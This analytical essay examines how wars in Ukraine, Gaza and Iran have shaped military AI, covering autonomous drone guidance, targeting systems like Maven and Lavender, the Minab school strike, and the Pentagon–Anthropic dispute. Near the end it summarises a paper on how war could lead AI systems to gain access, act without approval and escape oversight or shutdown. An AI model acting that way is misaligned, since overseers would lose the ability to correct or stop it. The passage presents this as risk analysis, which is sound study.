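Military AI has had only a few years to keep or lose its wartime shape, compared with decades for reactors, ciphers and chips, so nobody can yet say what will last. But we can already identify which uses came first in each war and look for signs that the fighting is changing AI elsewhere. Much of the evidence comes from armies describing their own successes or from anonymous officials, and some of it is disputed.

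### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Human pilots steer most small attack drones in Ukraine remotely, using video from the drone. The radio link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or comes within range of a jammer. With machine vision, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers toward it without a signal. Until recently, armies used machine vision at scale only for this final approach, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

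Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Developers and soldiers have reasons to give optimistic figures, but even a smaller gain would lower the cost of each hit. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and guidance adds $100. At a 15 percent success rate, one hit takes an average of 6.7 ordinary drones and costs about $3,300, while at 75 percent it takes 1.3 guided drones and costs $800.

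By 2025, Ukrainian units were also using software that lets one human operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinates the attack automatically (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, 2026).

That may have changed on July 6, 2026, when Russian drones hit a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Seven weeks later, the New York Times reported that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them. Ukrainian investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. Inside they found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars and is made by the American company Nvidia. It was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code for recognizing targets.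 They believe an operator sends such a drone to a place like a gas station, where it selects its own aim point, such as the propane tanks.

There is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that it selected its own target. Some cruise missiles have navigated by comparing the ground with stored images since the 1980s, and that alone doesn't amount to selecting a target. The claim that this drone did more rests on code described by experts who were working with Ukraine, a party to the war. The reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The report of an autonomous strike is therefore credible but not established as fact.

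*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop. They may not be the first such deaths in any war. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish drones capable of attacking without a data link, but it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone that way. In Russian-occupied Crimea, Ukraine is testing systems that select their own targets, but there are no reports of deaths from those tests.

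### Target lists in Gaza

The best-documented use of AI in Ukraine is military. AI use in Gaza began with intelligence work. Israeli officers used software to sort information about people and buildings, and the results became lists of bombing targets.

The Israeli military confirmed part of this in November 2023, when it said that a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, helped it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until earlier that year, said the system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas analysts used to produce about 50 a year.

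The claims about a second system, Lavender, come mainly from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine. In Abraham's April 2024 article, they said Lavender rated how likely individuals were to be militants and had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. They relied on an earlier check of a sample, which had found the system right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

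The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that Lavender existed but disagree about what it did and how carefully officers checked its output. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the military's records.

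Civilian companies supplied some of the computing. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian and its partners reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Some of the codebreakers' early computer suppliers could hardly have done the same, because they depended on secret orders to survive.

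### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The Pentagon has openly described the Maven Smart System's role. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then suggested which unit should strike a target, with what weapon and from what direction. Since late 2024 it had also included Anthropic's Claude, which let commanders ask for lists of, for example, missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

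US forces also used AI purely to pass on information. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), written for The Washington Institute by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, cites a general who credited AI with cutting the time it took to warn aircrews of Iranian threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The same software found targets, helped to plan attacks and assessed the damage, so the line between military and intelligence use had almost disappeared in this war.

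It is much less clear that AI helped to win the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said they achieved their military objectives in under 40 days. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that his forces had nearly run out of listed targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

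The Pentagon's wartime decision in March to make Maven a program of record already looks durable, because that status is meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical commentary, adds that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes. But Maven was nine years old by then, and the Pentagon had been expanding it in peacetime, so the war may only have hastened the decision.

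### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children; a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Klare gives a figure of over 170.

At least one American missile hit the school, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By July the administration had not directly accepted blame, and in late November the Pentagon had still not published its investigation. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from leaks.

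Bloomberg published the fullest leaked account in September, and *Explained| How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarizes it. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts noticed, but the change never reached the military's main targeting database. Officials familiar with the inquiry also blamed hurried timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

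AI's share of the blame is in dispute. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision. These accounts can all be true, because software can recommend a target from an outdated record and a person can approve it without checking.

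The same record might have led to the same strike without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after intelligence officers misidentified the building and out-of-date databases did not reveal the mistake. AI probably matters most because it increases the number of targets. If one record in a thousand contains an error this serious, a campaign against 50 targets will most likely avoid it, while one against 13,000 would hit about 13 such places on average. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error. He added that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent it.

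Minab, the worst known failure of the war, has so far led to more AI in targeting. The American command afterwards tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The army likewise kept its Patriot batteries after they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of targeting decisions.

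### The Pentagon as a small customer

Early military orders mattered for reactors and machine tools because there were few other buyers, whereas the companies that make large language models have many other customers.

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day, so the full $200 million is little more than one day's revenue. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so $200 million is just under two days' revenue for OpenAI.

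These contract limits exclude secret work and anything the Pentagon buys through other companies. But even if the Pentagon actually spent ten times as much on Anthropic's models, or $1 billion a year, it would account for only about 1.5 percent of Anthropic's annual sales, which would be $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. By comparison, the American government bought almost half of all semiconductors in 1960.

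Military buyers have more influence over products built on AI models than over the models themselves. Palantir, the company behind Maven, earned about 55 percent of its revenue from governments in 2024, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. The Pentagon also requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Wartime demand could therefore determine how targeting software and military drones develop but barely change Claude or ChatGPT for civilian users.

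### Anthropic's refusal

A small customer with legal powers can still put pressure on a supplier. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current AI was too unreliable for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. The Pentagon said it had no plans for unlawful uses and that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do.

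On February 27, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign threats. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. American forces still used Claude in the campaign because it was already part of Maven. Switching was difficult enough to matter for months, but the Pentagon evidently did not think it was locked in.

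Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled the Pentagon's measures against the company "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Under her ruling, the Pentagon may choose another supplier if it dislikes Anthropic's terms, but it may not punish the company by ordering other agencies to cut ties or telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

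The second case was narrower and fell under a different law, on federal supply chain security. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the risk label, with one judge dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was considering its options. The court read the law broadly, and Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon.

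The dispute is evidence about control and rules, two of the features that can last. A precedent that lets the Pentagon exclude an American company after a dispute over permitted uses could outlast any particular model. But this dispute began before the bombing, so the precedent would come from military procurement in general and be only loosely connected to the war.

### Export controls on a public model

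On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model.

Earlier that month, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

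This control goes further than the old export limits on encryption, and its reasoning resembles that of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The United States was at war in June, but it's hard to tell whether the war made any difference, because fear of what hackers could do with the models would have been reason enough in peacetime. The control lasted only 19 days, so it shows only that the government can act quickly.

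### Negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, although governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the United Nations convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. The talks require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries in the General Assembly voted for further talks, while Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The United States voted for that resolution but opposed a similar one in 2025.

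The negotiators' draft text concerns weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. It would ban those that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the rest. It would cover the Zaporizhzhia drone if the reports about it are right. It would probably not cover Maven, the AI system that the United States used most in Iran, because a person approves each strike, however quickly.

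Since 2012, before any of the three wars began, American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without defining how much is appropriate. The fighting may still make a treaty harder to reach, since Russia and Ukraine would now have to give up working prototypes. But wartime use can also make a treaty easier to reach, as the ban on poison gas shows.

### Electricity, submarines and online shops

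In *Engines of Power* (2023), Allan Dafoe and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding offer a theory of why civilian industry might matter more than wartime orders. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and keeps improving. They argue that such a technology changes armies in many ways at once and after long delays, with much of the effect coming through the wider economy. It favors armed forces that can draw on a broad civilian industry.

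Their main example is electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. Ships acquired searchlights, then radios and electrically powered gun turrets. One of the largest military effects was indirect and came six decades later, when American dams powered the smelting of huge amounts of aluminum for aircraft in the Second World War. No army could have created that capacity with a few early orders for electrical equipment.

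Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity with the submarine, a narrow technology that had hardly any civilian customers. The US Navy bought its first modern submarine in 1900. In September 1914, one German submarine sank three British cruisers in a morning and killed more than 1,400 sailors. A navy could get such results with a few specialized shipyards. But submarines ran on electric motors and batteries under water, so they too relied on the civilian electrical industry.

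The recent wars mostly support this theory. Anthropic developed Claude mainly for commercial customers, and Nvidia sells its minicomputers for robots and factory cameras. The theory has been less accurate about who benefits. Nvidia does not sell the minicomputer in Russia, but Ruberry notes that buyers can get it through resale markets. A country seems able to get a cheap part as long as a broad civilian industry exists somewhere in the world. This is unlikely to be true of a system like Maven, which needs data centers and constant support from its maker.

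Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war, doubts that AI's commercial success will carry over easily to war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article from the winter of 2023–24, he argues that AI needs plentiful, relevant data and clear agreement about what its users want. Business usually supplies both, because laws, contracts and shared standards make behavior fairly regular. An online shop sees millions of similar purchases and can easily tell whether a recommendation led to a sale. In war, the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics, and commanders on the same side may disagree about what counts as winning. Lindsay therefore expects AI to be most useful for military work that looks most like office work, such as administration and logistics.

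The Iran campaign fits his argument well. Software could rank radar stations by importance, but nobody had a reliable way to measure whether destroying them would bring the war closer to an end. The outdated record at Minab was a failure of ordinary record keeping, and AI depended on that record keeping without fixing it.

Drone guidance is a harder case for Lindsay's argument. A tank looks much the same every time, and a hit is easy to recognize. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian organization, OCHI, had collected two million hours of drone video from the war that developers could use to train AI. Both sides keep changing their camouflage and defenses, so old video becomes less useful, but new video arrives every day.

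Lindsay disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about how readily AI moves from business to war, but neither argument gives much reason to expect the military-first scenario, in which civilian AI descends from military AI.

### Ukraine's drone makers

The best evidence for that scenario is the drone industry that grew up in Ukraine after 2022. According to officials, the number of drone makers grew from a handful to about 500 by 2025, and they produced more than two million drones in 2024. Hardly any of this would exist without the war. Soldiers tell manufacturers within days what has stopped working, and units can choose their own equipment through an online market run by the government, so a company that sells a poor drone quickly loses orders.

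The war has also changed the direction of drone development. Civilian drone makers compete on camera quality and ease of use, while Ukrainian engineers need drones that are cheap enough to lose and that keep working under jamming. Machine vision is one way to cope with jamming. Another is to control the drone through a thin optical fiber that it unwinds as it flies, which jammers cannot interrupt. Russia began using fiber-optic drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed.

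The competition between fiber and machine vision could have lasting consequences, because fiber keeps a pilot in control until impact, while machine vision can eventually make the pilot unnecessary. Fiber adds weight and can snag or break, so it suits shorter flights. If combat had made fiber good enough for most attacks, armies would have had less reason to develop autonomous targeting. Both are still in heavy use, and neither has become entrenched.

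Other countries are copying Ukraine. In 2025 the Pentagon started a program to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones, a type it had largely ignored before. This change of direction has already spread beyond the war that caused it, which is stronger evidence for the weak form of the first-use claim than anything in the market for language models.

The war in Ukraine created only part of today's drone warfare. Small attack drones were developed from hobbyists' racing drones, and many of their motors, cameras and other parts come from Chinese factories that grew by serving civilians. Combat skills also spread abroad, but not always from Ukraine. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. Yet Kempkey and colleagues point out that drone attacks by cartels in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260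 in the first half of 2023, before those reports.

Whether the industry survives peace may depend on civilian demand, the same factor that separated radar engineers from makers of artificial limbs. Software that steers a drone without satellite signals could be useful for deliveries, farming and inspecting power lines. There is much less civilian demand for a $500 drone that flies only once. Ukrainian companies could also survive on exports and on orders from their own army, which fears another invasion. In that case, peacetime procurement would again be a major reason the industry lasted.

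### Does war make it easier to lose control of AI?

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether smaller wars might have a different kind of lasting effect, by making a catastrophe more likely. Researchers usually concentrate on war between great powers, but smaller wars might also add to the risk. The paper's term for them is non-great-power conflict, which includes civil wars, proxy wars and attacks by a great power on a weaker country. Russia's war in Ukraine and the American campaign in Iran both qualify. One possible catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems act on their own in pursuit of objectives that their operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override.

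They reason that testing an AI system and correcting its goals take time and may reduce its performance. A government that fears losing a war may therefore use the system in command, logistics or intelligence before that work is finished.

War may then give the system more power. Commanders under threat value speed, so they may give it access to secret data or let it issue orders or act without approval. A system whose goals differ from theirs would have better information and fewer people watching it. Kempkey and colleagues think this is most plausible in a fragile state after years of fighting, where AI replaces officials the state no longer has.

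Finally, a war zone makes problems with AI harder to notice and stop. Inspectors may not know what is happening there or whether an AI system caused it, and they may have no authority or safe way to shut the system down. Systems from different armies may interact in ways that nobody predicted. Once a government has built AI into its infrastructure, removing it is expensive. Leaders who believe that an early lead will be decisive are especially likely to make such choices. This part of the argument is a version of the first-use claim in which the lock-in happens inside a state instead of a market.

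Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative of their topics, decline to put numbers on it, and give several reasons why they might be wrong. An unpredictable weapon can be disastrous for its owner, so war may make commanders more cautious. Making AI safer may reduce its performance only slightly. Ordinary competition over AI may create as much haste as war does. People may keep the power to override and audit the systems, and AI could strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption. Satellite images and public data may make war zones easier to observe. The argument also assumes that countries and groups outside the great powers will get AI capable enough to be dangerous.

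The recent wars provide only indirect evidence. The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions on Claude looks like pressure for wider permissions, though it came before the bombing of Iran. The Minab strike suggests that people check less carefully when software determines how fast they work, but there is no sign that Maven was pursuing aims of its own. The recent loss-of-control incidents that Kempkey and colleagues cite come from the UK's AI Security Institute and an OpenAI model evaluation, not from a battlefield. At present, the strongest objection seems to be that peacetime competition creates the same haste, given how quickly companies are automating their own AI research.

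### Was war the first major use of AI?

War came too late in the development of most kinds of AI to set their course, contrary to what the first-use claim assumes. By the early 1980s, companies were using expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, to configure computer orders. In the 1990s, banks used neural networks to read checks. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, companies had for years been using machine learning to choose advertisements, filter spam and translate web pages for billions of people. ChatGPT appeared that November and reached its first hundred million users as a civilian product.

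The US military used AI in war decades before these conflicts. In the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, its planners used an AI program called DART to schedule the movement of troops and equipment, with up to 50,000 vehicles, people and pieces of cargo in a single plan. The Pentagon's research agency said that DART alone had repaid its thirty years of investment in AI. On the broadest definition, this was arguably the first major wartime use of AI, and it was a success.

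DART had little effect on later AI. It relied on planning and scheduling techniques, while today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from data. The neural network that started the current boom in 2012 learned to recognize ordinary photographs from the internet, and its designers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. If the first wartime use reliably set the path of AI as a whole, AI in 2026 would look more like DART.

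The answer is different for some military systems. Software that picks people or buildings to attack has no direct civilian equivalent, although it borrows methods from fraud detection and advertising. Cheap drones that find and hit a target by themselves had almost no users of any kind before 2022, so the war in Ukraine was their first major use.
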